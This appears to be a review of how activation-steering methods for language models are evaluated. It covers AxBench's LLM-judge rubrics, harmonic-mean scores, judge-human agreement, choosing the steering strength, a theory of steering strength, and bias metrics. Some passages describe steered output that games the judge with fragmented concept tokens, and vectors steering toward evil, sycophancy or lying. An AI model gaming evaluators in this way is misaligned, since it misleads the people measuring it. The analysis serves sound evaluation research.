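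*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, and several later benchmarks copy its scoring rules. Its concepts are short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "biographical information about a person", and language models wrote most of the descriptions. The team sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and paired each concept with ten requests from AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions for chatbots. The steered model writes up to 128 tokens in reply to each request, at each of 14 steering strengths.

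The requests are usually unrelated to the concept. In one published sample, the model has to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each reply from 0 to 2 on three scales, using a separate prompt for each scale.

| Rating | What the judge sees | What it rates | What it must disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
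| Concept | Concept and reply | Whether the reply clearly incorporates the concept | Grammar and logical coherence |
| Instruction | Request and reply | Whether the reply is on the topic of the request | Grammar, coherence and informativeness |
| Fluency | Reply only | Whether the text reads naturally | Relevance, completeness and informativeness |

Wu and colleagues split the ratings because, when they asked for one overall rating, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the request. They added a fluency rating because a model "can cheat by generating fragmented tokens that relate to the concept". The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

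The concept rubric instructs the judge to ignore grammar, but it also reserves a 2 for "more natural integration" and gives a 1 to a concept that appears "minimally or awkwardly". Broken text containing the right words therefore fits the description of a 1. Four of the published samples for the natural-selection request received a 1, including these three.

| Method | What the model wrote | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
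|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A comparison of natural selection to a sculptor refining a work | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | A report on natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Directly optimised vector | Fragments, with "good time" and "happy" among them | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gibberish in the last row gets the same concept rating as a readable explanation, but the fluency and instruction ratings separate them, as Wu and colleagues intended. The problem in the middle row is harder to catch. Its text is fluent and cheerful but treats natural selection as an organised gathering. None of the three rubrics covers factual accuracy, so a reply could get full marks on all of them and still answer the question wrongly.

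The training examples favour the same kind of text. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write replies that show each concept, and told it to keep them related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Direct optimisation trains the vector on those replies. The same model also judges the results, under a rubric that again disregards coherence, so a weakness in how it interprets a concept can affect both the training data and the score. *MetaSteer* (2026) raises this as a general concern about steering research, where one frontier model often both generates and evaluates the outputs.

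AxBench also tested how well various methods could tell passages that contain a concept from passages that lack it. To make the test harder, some passages without the concept used a word associated with it in a different sense. The judge's concept rating reached an average AUROC of 0.929, and a simple classifier that counts words and ignores their order reached 0.914. The classifier had training examples for each concept and the judge did not, so the similar scores don't show that the judge counts words. But word counts sorted these passages almost as well as the judge did, so the judge's high score is weak evidence that its ratings depend on anything more than vocabulary.

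The difficult passages also test only whether the judge confuses two senses of a word, not whether it can distinguish between similar concepts. Suppose a vector meant to make stories cruel only makes them gloomy. A judge asked about cruelty might find it "somewhat present" and award a 1, which would raise the average rating. A researcher could expose this by asking the judge to rate gloominess in the same stories. If that rating rises sooner or further than the cruelty rating, the vector has probably captured gloominess.

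### Broken text that keeps its concept rating

Long conversations show more clearly that the concept rating can stay high while the text deteriorates. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations about five AxBench concepts, with 30 conversations for each method. Their method, CCS, starts from a difference of means and removes directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does. An LLM judge rated each reply for concept and fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

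| Method | Concept | Fluency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE (a singular vector of the activations) | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt naming the concept | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

The difference-of-means vector drove the model into repetition loops, but its concept score barely changed over 20 turns. By the end, half of the replies still got credit for the concept, and four-fifths of those had a fluency rating of 0. With the system prompt, every reply remained readable, and far more replies were both readable and on the concept than with the vector. A paper that reported only the concept score would instead describe the vector as stable and the system prompt as deteriorating.

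For some concepts, even a separate fluency rating cannot distinguish successful steering from damage to the model. Xenos and colleagues left concepts about punctuation and function words (such as "the" and "and") out of their human study, because there "successful steering is indistinguishable from degraded generation". A page of commas fully expresses the concept "punctuation marks and their occurrences", but a damaged model might also write one. The fluency judge would give the page a 0 whether the vector represents punctuation or has simply damaged the model.

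The gibberish sample from AxBench shows how easily text could satisfy a judge without expressing the concept. Its vector was for pleasant experiences, but most of the words in the output are function words such as "and", "the" and "you", broken up by stray punctuation. A judge looking for function words or punctuation would have found plenty. Random-vector controls are therefore especially important when the concept is function words or punctuation, since random vectors might also produce many commas.

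The problem affects more than a few odd cases. Wu and colleagues note that the automated labels behind their concept list often describe individual tokens and miss higher-level ideas. Xenos and colleagues excluded ambiguous concepts from their human study but kept them in their main automated comparison, which covers all 50 held-out AxBench concepts. Their human ratings therefore cannot show how well the judge handled the ambiguous concepts.

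### One member standing for a whole category

A judge can also give full marks to a vector that is much narrower than the concept it is named after. If the concept is "animals" and the judge checks whether a reply mentions any animal, a model that always brings up dogs will get a perfect score. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a diversity score to detect this and combines it with AxBench's three ratings. The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

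To compute it, an LLM lists every member of the category that appears in the steered replies, and assigns each to a subcategory such as mammals or birds. The team then calculates the Shannon entropy of each list,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of mentions that go to member or subcategory *i*. The entropy is zero if a single member takes all the mentions and highest if the mentions are evenly spread. The team normalises the two entropies and adds them, which gives a score from 0 to 2.

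In an invented example, the only possible animals are dogs, horses, sparrows and eagles. A model writes 30 replies: 27 mention dogs, one mentions horses, one mentions sparrows and one mentions eagles. Every reply gets a concept rating of 2. Dividing each entropy by its largest possible value gives 0.31 for the animals and 0.35 for the split between mammals and birds, so the diversity score is only 0.67 out of 2.

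Appapogu and colleagues report that ordinary additive steering often collapsed onto a few members of the category in this way. They mention it in a footnote, without numbers, as their reason for using a different edit:

h ← (1 − α)h + αs

Here *s* is a point sampled from the region of activation space that a method associates with the concept, and the edit moves the activation partway towards *s*. All the published diversity scores come from this edit, so they don't measure how severe the collapse is with ordinary addition.

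The scores for Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models, show why diversity and concept presence should be reported separately. With the sampled edit, a single difference-of-means direction scored 1.42 for diversity but only 0.63 for concept presence. The animals, plants and other examples it produced were varied, but many replies contained none. A multi-dimensional version of the method scored 1.53 for diversity and 1.64 for concept presence. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.90 for diversity, the lowest of any method compared, so prompting can also produce narrow output.

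A vector might also reproduce the category members it was built from without capturing the category. Appapogu and colleagues left some members out when building each representation, then counted the members in the replies that were absent from the training data. For animals, the single difference-of-means direction produced 41 on average. ReFT-r1, a direction from AxBench trained to both detect and steer a concept, produced 6. These are raw counts, and ReFT-r1 also had the lowest concept rating on this model, so the gap partly reflects how seldom it mentioned the category. The share of mentions that were new would be a better measure of generalisation.

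### Counting the word "Wait"

Keyword counts take less compute than LLM judges and are easier to reproduce, but they are also the easiest scores for a steering vector to change directly. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used one in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* to study backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. They measured the fraction of words in the model's written reasoning that were "wait" or "hmm".

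The team steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. They built difference-of-means vectors at layer 10 of 32, from positions roughly 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began. They recorded the activations in both the reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as each processed the same text. Vectors from either model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often.

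Ward and colleagues' results suggest that the vectors do not cause backtracking simply by raising the logit of "wait", as a constant bias would. They used the logit lens to measure each vector's average direct effect on the logits of all tokens containing "wait" or "but". They found no significant positive effect for the base-model vector at layer 10. Vectors from later layers did raise these logits directly, but they were less effective for steering. If the direct increase were responsible for the backtracking, those vectors should have worked best.

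The test covers only the direct path, so the remaining 22 layers could still turn the vector into a tendency to write "Wait", whether or not the model has reason to backtrack. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so any such tendency must depend on something that the reasoning training introduced.

The test can't show whether the model reconsiders anything after writing "Wait". The team compared the keyword count with GPT-4o's labels and with human labels, and concluded that the count was acceptable for their purposes. In ordinary reasoning, the count works because the model tends to write "wait" when it changes course. Steering could make the model write the word without changing course, and agreement between the count and the labels on unsteered text would not reveal this. A direct check would compare the reasoning before and after each "Wait" to see whether the method or the provisional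 answer had changed.

Ward and colleagues found that adding random Gaussian noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" noticeably more often, and they describe the output as coherent and more inclined to backtrack. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise or any of their other controls, which included vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The vector's direction clearly matters, but some of the increase over the unsteered model may come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

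Counting keywords is a sound measure when the target is the word itself. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) presents a benchmark with three levels of detail. In its sentiment section, for example, the targets narrow from enthusiasm to celebratory emphasis to using the word "hooray". A text search can check the last target, but the benchmark uses GPT-4.1-mini to rate all three levels from 0 to 4.

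On Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means steering raised the average concept rating from 1.40 to 2.79 for broad sentiment targets, but only from 0.00 to 0.07 for targets at the "hooray" level. Each target had its own vector, so a method that works for a broad quality may fail for a specific word. Ratings also need an unsteered baseline. The unsteered model earned more than a third of the available points for broad sentiment, so a reader who saw only the steered score would attribute all 2.79 points to the vector. Xu and colleagues had already rewritten their questions to avoid hinting at the target, since a leading question can raise the concept rating without any steering.

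### Do judges agree with people?

The main argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Yang and colleagues make this argument for the AxBench prompts, which they use. In AxBench's check, five people each rated 30 steered replies, produced by six methods on Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the human raters and 0.57 among the raters.

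The argument is stronger than it looks from a correlation of 0.58, because individual human ratings contain random error, which lowers their correlation with anything else. If 0.58 compares the judge with individual raters, and the raters' errors are independent, the judge's correlation with the average of a very large group would be about 0.58/√0.57, or 0.77. But the sample is small. If all five people rated the same 30 replies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

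*MetaSteer* reports a similar check on 50 outputs from two earlier steering papers. GPT-4o-mini and a postgraduate student each rated every output, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of about 0.70. With only one human rater, the check can't measure how much people differ. The version of the correlation used also isn't affected by constant differences, so a judge that always gave one point more than the student would still get a perfect 1.

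Xenos and colleagues ran a larger human study, in which 23 people rated 296 replies from four steering methods and an unsteered model without knowing which method produced each one. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using AxBench's prompts. The people and the judge ranked the five in the same order, but their agreement on individual replies depended on the rating.

| Rating | Judge–human rank correlation | Exact agreement between people |
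|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Instruction | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

The low correlation for fluency matters because AxBench relies on the fluency score to penalise fragmented tokens. People gave 77% of the replies the top fluency rating, whereas the judge gave 59% of them a score of 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter standard and to the lack of variation in the human ratings. Their explanation is plausible, and the judge may still recognise outright gibberish, which was probably rare in this sample. But the study provides little evidence that the judge can tell slightly damaged text from good text.

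The human standard for the concept rating is also uncertain. Only 94 replies had more than one rater, and on those, two raters gave the same concept rating little more than half the time. Xenos and colleagues also had to clarify AxBench's wording for the human raters. They told raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the reply, because raters otherwise marked down the out-of-place insertions that steering is meant to produce. The judge kept the original wording. The resulting correlation shows that people and the judge can apply a similar rule about whether a concept is present, but not that people would have chosen this rule to decide whether a reply expresses the concept. The raters' first reactions suggest that some would not.

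Studies outside steering also suggest caution about LLM judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Only 27 of those also passed a stricter test of whether they agreed with people on individual items as closely as people agreed with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with human ratings at 0.28 and 0.34, and both rated more generously than people did. The two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, so a second LLM judge can confirm the first one's mistakes.

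### Agreement on the outputs that steering selects

A judge's average agreement with people is measured over a mixture of outputs, but researchers report the outputs that scored best. In an invented example, people and a judge rate 1,000 replies produced at many steering strengths, and they agree on 900 of them, or 90%. The other 100 replies list words associated with the concept without expressing it, and the judge gives them a 2 where people give a 0. If most of those 100 replies come from one strength, that strength may well have the highest concept rating from the judge. A researcher who picks it will report mainly replies that the judge got wrong.

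Testing on new requests does not solve this. AxBench chooses each strength on half of the requests and reports results on the other half, so that a lucky score on a few requests does not decide the result. But the same judge rates both halves, so a strength that produces text the judge consistently overrates will do well on both.

The judge penalises some faulty vectors. Xenos and colleagues deliberately built vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. One of these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic, and its combined score for concept, instruction and fluency fell from 0.565 to 0.306. However, an unrelated topic is relatively easy to notice, and the experiment does not test vectors that produce the concept's vocabulary without expressing the concept.

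Their human study comes closer to testing the effect of selection, because people rated each method at the settings that had scored best with the judge. If selection had mainly exploited the judge's errors, the human scores should have been much lower. For CCS, the combined score was 1.01 from both people and the judge, but for the next-best method the two scores differed, at 0.50 and 0.66. The match for CCS may also partly reflect errors that cancel out. Across all the methods, people rated fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did, so they could have rated CCS lower on the concept or relevance and still given it the same combined score. Separate human and judge averages for each rating, at the selected strength, would show whether they did.

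## How steering strength raises the score while the text breaks down

Increasing the steering strength usually raises the concept score and makes the text worse. Researchers therefore have to choose a strength, and a method's published score depends partly on how they choose it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain theoretically how strength affects a model's output, for difference-of-means vectors in a simplified model.

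### A theory of steering strength

The simplified model has no layers. Each context (the text so far) has its own vector, which training can set freely, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. The theory also assumes that:

- each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts;
- each context contains tokens from only one concept;
- a token has one probability after any context from its own concept, and a lower one after any other context;
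- the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the first two assumptions are unrealistic. Real texts mix concepts, and an abstract concept such as deception has no fixed list of words.

Let P be the contexts with the concept that went into the vector, and N the contexts without it. The log-odds of a token *z* are

M(z) = mean of ln p(z) over P − mean of ln p(z) over N

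A token with log-odds of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely after a typical context in P as after a typical one in N. Because the model is linear, adding αv raises each token's logit by αM(z), plus a constant that is the same for every token and so has no effect. The steered probabilities are

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

This is the constant bias from the contradiction experiment, extended from two labels to the whole vocabulary.

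In an invented example, the concept is "pets" and the vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "the", with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.

| α | "cat" | "dog" | "the" | Concept ("cat" or "dog") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Steering raises the concept probability from 0.10 to 0.99, a nearly perfect score, but at α = 4 the model writes "cat" 98% of the time. Even "dog", which is also a pet, is less likely than it was without steering.

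The rate at which a token's probability changes explains the collapse:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M under p_α)

A token gains probability while its log-odds are above the current average and loses it once they are below. The average keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards tokens with higher log-odds. The probability of "dog" peaks at about 0.105 when α is 1.45, and then declines. The average can never exceed the largest log-odds, so all the probability ends up on the token with the largest log-odds, or is split between tokens that tie for the largest.

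Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept still rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, so a score based on that total can't reveal the collapse. They write that the probability of most other concepts returns to its unsteered value at high strengths, but the limit in their theorem is zero.

Under this formula, if the prompt comes from the same concept as every context in N, α = 1 produces exactly the model's probabilities after a context with the concept. Higher strengths exaggerate the concept beyond anything in the training data.

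The theory's measure of damage is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next in a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

½ × (variance of M) × α²

where the variance is over the unsteered next-token probabilities, averaged across contexts. In the example the variance is 0.2275. At α = 0.1 the formula gives an increase of 0.0011, close to the exact 0.0012. At α = 2 it gives 0.46, but the exact figure is 1.09, enough to triple the perplexity. The quadratic rule therefore holds only near zero.

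Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. In their theory, this follows from assuming perfect training, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can have, and any change to its probabilities raises it.

Real transformers differ from the simplified model at high strengths because they normalise the activation before computing the logits. When αv is very large, the prompt's contribution becomes negligible after normalisation, and the logits approach those that the vector would produce alone. The output probabilities are then the same for every prompt, though they need not concentrate on a single token. Cross-entropy also levels off, whereas in the simplified model it keeps growing.

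### Measured curves for text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer model with nine million parameters to Qwen3-8B, with 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. As predicted, most tracked tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. At early layers, the tokens that ended up dominant were less often related to the concept.

For the joy vector at α = 200, the dominant tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". For the lying vector, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which a model can repeat without lying.

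To measure concept probability in whole replies, the team sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked an LLM judge whether the concept was present. They told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a high score at high strength could come from complete gibberish. Most curves of concept probability against strength were S-shaped, though less cleanly for harder concepts such as lying. Some curves dipped before rising again, either because punctuation became the most likely token or, for "evil", because the judge had counted merely gloomy words at lower strengths.

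Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near α = 0, rose with steering strength in both directions, and levelled off at high strengths, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell as the strength of the "evil" vector increased.

The reweighting formula may explain why fluency is hard to preserve when the concept doesn't suit the prompt. "Cat" starts with a probability of 0.05 and overtakes "the" at α = 1.45. A token with the same log-odds but a starting probability of one in a million would need α = 6.9 to overtake "the", and by then "cat" would dominate the output.

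Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found a similar limit in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They steered towards 50 concepts and recorded which tokens gained probability. As long as average fluency stayed above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering. In Llama and Mistral, other tokens gained substantial probability only at strengths where fluency had fallen below 0.6. In Gemma and Qwen, the gains still went mostly to the already likely tokens at those strengths.

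Random directions gave the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the prompt. The limit is less strict than 2.5% suggests, since that is 3,200 tokens in a 128,000-token vocabulary. It is still a problem for benchmarks such as AxBench, which pair concepts with unrelated requests. The concept's words may start out so unlikely that they appear only when steering is strong enough to damage the text.

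### Measured curves for images

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) compared steered text with steered images. They used three models that generate both with the same weights, and eight concepts such as happy versus sad and clean versus dirty. An LLM judge saw a steered and an unsteered output in random order and chose which showed more of the concept. The concept rate is the share of pairs on which the judge chose correctly. They told the judge to ignore quality and warned it that a broken or repetitive output could still show the concept clearly. The same LLM rated quality separately, without seeing the concept or the steering strength.

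| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept rate | Peaks at about 0.4 of the strength range, then falls | Keeps rising; above 90% of its maximum at 0.6 of the range |
| Quality, relative to unsteered output | About three-quarters at 0.4 of the range, then collapses | About 90% at 0.6 of the range, then keeps declining slowly |

When text is oversteered, the concept rate eventually falls, because the judge can no longer tell that gibberish is happier than a normal reply. For images, the concept rate doesn't reveal the damage. It is highest at the strongest setting tested, where image quality is lowest, so a researcher who chose the strength by concept rate alone would pick that setting. Image quality declines gently, so the damage is smaller than for text. These results are averages over all the models and concepts. The strength ranges for text and images differ, so a strength of 0.4 for text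 isn't comparable with 0.4 for images.

How the text's score changes with steering strength also depends on the judge's instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked the judge whether the text contained any word related to the concept, and their concept scores mostly stayed high at large strengths. Zeng and colleagues asked the judge to look for a clear difference between two outputs, and their score fell when the text broke down.

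Averaging over all strengths avoids having to choose one, but it includes broken outputs in the score. Zeng and colleagues summarise each vector by the area under its concept-rate curve. They set the strength range so that the largest one or two of the five strengths in each direction produced some incoherent text or broken images. Up to two-fifths of the strengths in each summary can therefore produce degenerate output, and an image that still shows the concept earns full credit even if it is broken.

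### Combining concept, relevance and fluency

AxBench's overall score discourages oversteering. For concept, instruction and fluency ratings *c*, *i* and *f*, the harmonic mean is

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The rule that a single zero makes the overall score zero matches the formula's limit as a rating shrinks towards zero.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
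| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The zero rule gives a score of zero to a reply steered too weakly to show the concept or too strongly to be readable. An ordinary average would give either reply 1.33, more than it would give a reply that is mediocre on all three ratings.

The overall score doesn't show which rating was low. A reply that hints at the concept in an otherwise good answer gets 1.5, from a 1 for concept and a 2 for everything else. The score is also 1.5 if the 1 is for instruction instead, meaning the reply fully expresses the concept but only partly addresses the request. If a higher strength turned every reply of the first kind into the second, the overall score would stay the same.

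In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report that their best method scored 0.871 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. When they separated the ratings, they found that the improvement came from the concept rating and that relevance to the request had dropped noticeably. Whether the method is better than prompting therefore depends on how much a user cares about getting an answer to the question.

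Averaging over replies loses more information. A mean overall score of 1.0 could come from every reply scoring 1, or from half scoring 2 and half scoring 0. The order of the calculation matters too. Suppose half the replies are rated 2 for concept and 0 on the other two ratings, and the other half are rated 0 for concept and 2 on the other two. Every reply has an overall score of 0, so the mean is 0, but averaging each rating first and then taking the harmonic mean gives 1.0. AxBench scores each reply before averaging.

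### Choosing the strength on the test prompts

When researchers use the same replies to choose a steering strength and to report its score, the score is inflated more or less depending on how many strengths they compare and how many replies they score at each one. Suppose they test 20 equally good strengths, and the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.7.

If researchers choose a separate strength for each feature from 20 replies per strength, the standard error of each average is 0.7/√20, or 0.16. The best of 20 strengths is then expected to score about 1.9 standard errors too high, which is 0.30 on a scale that ends at 2. If they choose one strength for 100 features together, each average rests on 2,000 replies and the inflation is only about 0.03. These figures are upper estimates, because in practice some strengths are clearly worse than others and are unlikely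 to score highest, and errors at neighbouring strengths are often similar.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposed concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness. They tried three strengths at each layer in the middle third of each model. At the best combination of layer and strength, the mean harmonic scores were 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B. Reporting only the best setting could hardly have inflated these scores by chance, because each average can include nearly 50,000 replies, from 24 prompts for each direction of each pair. The risk would have been much greater if they had chosen the best setting separately for each concept, because each average would have included far fewer replies.

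Choosing the steering strength on some prompts and scoring it on others, as AxBench does, removes this inflation. Cross-validation repeats the split. With 20 prompts in four groups of five, the researcher chooses the strength on 15 prompts, records the score on the remaining five, and rotates until every group has served as the test set. Cross-validation makes better use of a small set of prompts than a single split and requires no extra generated text.

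### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The selection rule affects a prominent ranking of steering methods. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, AxBench gave sparse-autoencoder features a mean overall score of 0.191. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices, scored 0.602, and prompting scored 1.075. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders, which they say can outperform simple baselines. But with their method for choosing and labelling features, sparse autoencoders only came close to AxBench's LoRA score and remained behind prompting.

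They made three changes. They labelled features with the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of descriptions written by a language model. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and label. They also chose a separate strength for each feature from 20 candidates, using four-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench had used one strength for all features.

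Cross-validation protects the scores from the inflation described above, but tuning each feature separately can also bring a real gain. Suppose feature A scores 1.4 at strength 100 and 0.2 at strength 300, and feature B does the opposite. The average score is 0.8 with a shared strength and 1.4 with separate strengths. Both numbers are valid, but the higher one measures the features after individual tuning, while the lower one measures them at a common setting. If another method scored 1.0 at a common setting, the ranking would depend on the rule for choosing strengths.

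Separately tuned strengths probably don't explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 randomly chosen features with their existing labels, and these scored about as low as AxBench had reported. If they tuned the strengths of these features in the same way, as the description of the experiment implies, tuning alone was not enough, and the choice of features and labels must have contributed. In a further test, features chosen by Jørgensen and Hansen's method steered better than random ones when both kept their existing labels.

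The comparison with LoRA is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, rather than running LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old, and they suggest that the model understands simpler labels such as "baseball" more easily. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The comparison with prompting is better controlled, since both methods had the same labels and 20 requests. The gap in concept ratings between the two mostly closed, although prompting still had the higher overall score.

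Held-out prompts don't prevent every choice from biasing the results. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned parts of their labelling method by hand, using concept ratings for layer 32 on seven of the 11 Stack Exchange sites. They didn't use layer 17 or the other four sites for this tuning, so the results there are the best test of the method. Settling the ranking of features and LoRA would require testing both on the same concepts with the same amount of tuning.

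### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Held-out selection makes the score at the chosen strength more reliable, but two methods may still damage the text by very different amounts at their best scores. Heyman and Vandeputte instead compare methods at the same level of coherence. They steered three models towards three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) and had LLM judges rate each reply for the trait and for coherence.

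For each method, they searched for the steering strengths whose average coherence was just above and just below a target, then interpolated the trait score between them. If coherence is 84 at one strength and 76 at the next, with trait scores of 50 and 70, the interpolated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 60. Because they chose strengths by coherence rather than by trait score, the search doesn't systematically favor trait scores that are high by chance.

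The two coherence targets were 80 and the higher level that prompting achieved. The results for Qwen2.5-7B depended heavily on the target.

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained to make prompted replies likely, one layer | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Vector trained to imitate a prompt's effect on activations, one layer | 71.6 | 48.8 |
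| The same, with a separate strength for each token | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| The same, with a separate strength for each token, at all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, the difference-of-means vector beats both trained vectors that use a constant strength, but it comes last by a wide margin at the coherence that prompting reaches. A paper could therefore support either ranking by reporting results at only one of these coherence levels.

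The table also shows that comparing methods at different coherence levels can change which one scores higher. Heyman and Vandeputte note that their one-layer method with token-specific strengths has a higher trait score than prompting on this model. It scores 83.3 at a coherence of 80, compared with 71.6 for prompting, but at equal coherence it scores 60.9, which is lower than prompting. The version that steers all layers scores higher than prompting even at equal coherence, so its advantage doesn't depend on accepting less coherent text.

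Two steering methods with the same average coherence can still differ in how often they fail completely. An average of 80 out of 100 could mean that every reply is slightly damaged, or that four-fifths are perfect and the rest are gibberish. The comparison also depends on the coherence judge. If the judge misses a particular kind of damage, the comparison will favour the method that causes it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a related procedure for a single method. Researchers first find the largest strength they can use before the output clearly degenerates, for example because it no longer depends on the prompt. Among the strengths below that point that keep the increase in cross-entropy within a fixed limit, they choose the one with the highest concept score. Like a coherence target, this limit stops a method from raising its concept score through unlimited damage, but setting the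 limit is still a matter of judgment and can change which method scores highest.

Researchers can combine held-out selection with matching, since the two solve different problems. For each method, they can find the steering strength that gives a coherence of 80 on one set of prompts, then report the concept score and coherence measured on another set. Repeating this at two or three coherence levels would show whether the ranking of methods holds or reverses, as it does with Qwen2.5-7B.

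## Lower scores for an unwanted behaviour obtained by suppressing something else

Researchers often steer a model to reduce a behaviour such as stereotyping or stating falsehoods. Any output without the behaviour lowers the score, whereas raising a concept score requires output that at least resembles the concept. If 30 of a model's 100 replies contain a stereotype, a vector that makes the model refuse or change the subject half the time, whatever the topic, cuts that to about 15. The replies that still address the prompt are as stereotyped as before. Shorter replies can also lower the rate, because they leave less room for a stereotype.

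### Stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated output

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped output in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated output, and aggregate scores concealed this. Raedler and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore measure "intervention fidelity", the degree to which an edit affects a model as its designers intended.

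An invented example shows how an aggregate score can hide such a difference. A model completes sentences about people with a stereotype, its opposite, or something unrelated. The bias ratio is the share of stereotyped completions among the first two kinds, so 0.50 means no preference between them.

| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
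| Vector A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vector B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Vector C | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Vectors A and B both bring the ratio to its ideal value. Vector A moves probability from stereotypes to their opposites. Vector B mainly reduces unrelated output, and it makes the model produce stereotypes more often. Vector C leaves the ratio unchanged but cuts the probability of a stereotype by four-fifths, because it makes the model rarely stay on the subject. The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish A from B, and ranking the vectors only by the probability of a stereotype would put C first.

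The usual way of building a bias vector does little to prevent it from lowering bias scores by suppressing something else. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* builds a difference-of-means vector from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts in StereoSet, a dataset of social stereotypes. Pairing the prompts removes much of the context they share, but neither group contains unrelated output, so the procedure doesn't limit the vector's effect on such output.

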